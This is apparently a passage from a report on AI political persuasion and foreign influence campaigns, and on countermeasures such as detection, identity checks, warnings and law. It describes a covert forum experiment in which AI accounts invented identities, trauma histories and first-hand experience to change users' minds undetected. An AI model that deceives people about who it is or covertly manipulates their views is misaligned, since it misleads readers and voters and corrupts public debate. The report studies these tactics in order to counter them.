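Tailoring replies to personal details made no clear difference, as in most of the large experiments on tailoring. The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to those users. Each AI reply was also the best of 16, while many users probably write theirs quickly.

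The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted from the forum, which left 478 of the 1,061. If deletions were spread evenly across methods and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the two best methods would have succeeded about 8% of the time, still about three times the rate for ordinary users.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can change minds outside a paid study. But everyone who awarded a delta had asked strangers to challenge their opinion, which few voters do. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 people were recorded as changing their minds in four months, not counting any other readers who were persuaded. A delta also doesn't show how long the change lasted.

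In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) write in one place that protests halted the experiment and in another that it had already finished. Their dates support the second version, because the researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April.

The outcry stopped the researchers from publishing their results as planned. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and that the accounts had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, had invented identities, and had profiled people. Reddit banned the accounts, the study's leader received a formal warning, and the researchers' paper was taken down.

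Reddit then let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background of trauma, and in 65% it appealed to first-hand experience. A language model has no such experience, so these claims deceived readers about who was speaking. Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources, and 93% disagreed with the original poster or challenged a premise. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments made no claim to authority.

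Many comments also relied on mental shortcuts. About 44% used a vivid example as evidence that something was common. The paper's summary also highlights confirmation bias, but its table shows this in 24% of comments, behind four other shortcuts. A language model labeled the comments, and two people who checked a sample agreed with about 95% of its labels. The analysis covers only the text, so it doesn't show which tactics earned deltas. But it does show that covert AI can invent a life story to suit each argument, which is an advantage over a chatbot that discloses it is AI.

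### Detection and bans

Detecting coordination mainly reduces a campaign's reach. Investigators look for accounts that behave too much alike, and platforms can then remove them together. But X's suspensions came after the Storm-1516 video had been seen hundreds of thousands of times. The large accounts didn't post it until about 12 hours after it appeared, so faster action might have prevented most of the views.

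AI makes fake accounts harder to detect in some ways, because it can give each account its own style. The Zurich researchers report that no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the study's comments. Detecting fake accounts also does little to stop real influencers who take money to spread a story.

Stopping influence campaigns depends as much on institutions as on software. The American government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government's cooperation with states and companies had weakened before the midterms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up their own election units, but Meta and other social media companies have also cut their safety teams in recent years.

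Bans and refusals by AI companies raise the cost of influence campaigns only a little. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several models, and Musser's estimates suggest that switching to an open model costs them little.

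Exposure probably hurts influence campaigns more. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed salaries and who to hire or fire. These reports helped OpenAI work out that the operators controlled the research centre. An operator who uses a commercial model to save labour may therefore give investigators evidence they couldn't have got from social media.

### Identity checks

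Checking who runs each account makes fake accounts more expensive to create. In the earlier example, a $1 account that got 1,000 views cost a tenth of a cent per view. If an identity check raised the price to $20, each view would cost 2 cents, which is still less than a view of a YouTube advert. But if the platform also removed the account after 100 views, each view would cost 20 cents. Identity checks therefore work best when platforms remove fake accounts quickly. They also burden honest users who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

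Platforms already publish weaker clues, such as where an account is based. One of the Iranian operation's personas claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's information showed that the account was based in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Such clues can weaken a message's effect only on people who look at them. One of the Storm-1516 videos spread even though X had publicly flagged that the account behind them might be hiding its location. No identity check would have exposed Dark Clark's local employees, who were real people using their own names.

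### Labels and warnings

Labels that identify AI seem to reduce its reach more than its persuasiveness. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that introduced themselves as AI persuaded about as many people as those that claimed to be human. But nearly everyone hung up on the AI volunteer that phoned voters in Ohio, so a label may put people off before the conversation starts. Campaigns that obey the law will lose the most reach, because covert operators won't label their accounts.

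A warning about persuasion works better than a label. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 3,208 Americans talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short notice saying that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. On average, the notice reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

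The warning's effect may be smaller in a typical conversation. When the researchers averaged the results in scale points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the change by 2.1 points, or about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The two methods weight the results differently, and the 8.4-point figure is very uncertain. A reduction of a quarter would be close to the 28% that DiGiuseppe and Robison found with their warning about political bias.

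Weakening the effect also raises the cost per person persuaded. If a campaign pays $74 per person, as in the first Meta trial, a 25% reduction in the effect would raise that to about $99, and a 48% reduction to about $142.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. A general warning may therefore help even when nobody knows how a chatbot is slanted. The warning also had no detectable effect on people's overall trust in AI. The experiments didn't test whether it still works after people have seen it many times, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users would have little reason to display it.

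### Rival messages

Rival persuasion weakens a campaign's net effect. Opponents can answer its arguments, expose any fakes, or use the same technology to argue the opposing side. Two campaigns might therefore both pay for AI conversations whose effects largely cancel out.

This protection depends on the opponent knowing what to answer. Anyone can see an advert or a viral video, and journalists can check it, but an opponent can't rebut a private conversation with a chatbot unless the user shares it. Rival messages also offer less protection in minor races that attract little money or news coverage, and in countries where the government controls the media.

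### Law

Law mainly hinders people and companies that a court can reach. Bode and Groome note that the United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, but not all require a disclaimer.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act goes further. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, it bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and it doesn't cover honest arguments, however persuasive. A company that secretly slanted its chatbot might break this rule, but a regulator would have to prove manipulation and likely harm. Internal documents could reveal the company's aims, but measuring the chatbot's effect from outside would take something like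 a randomised experiment.

The ban does little to stop operators in Russia or Iran, who can ignore European regulators. It has more force against the owners of feeds and chatbots, who have staff, customers and revenue in Europe. These owners don't need fake accounts, so detecting coordination and checking identities wouldn't stop them.
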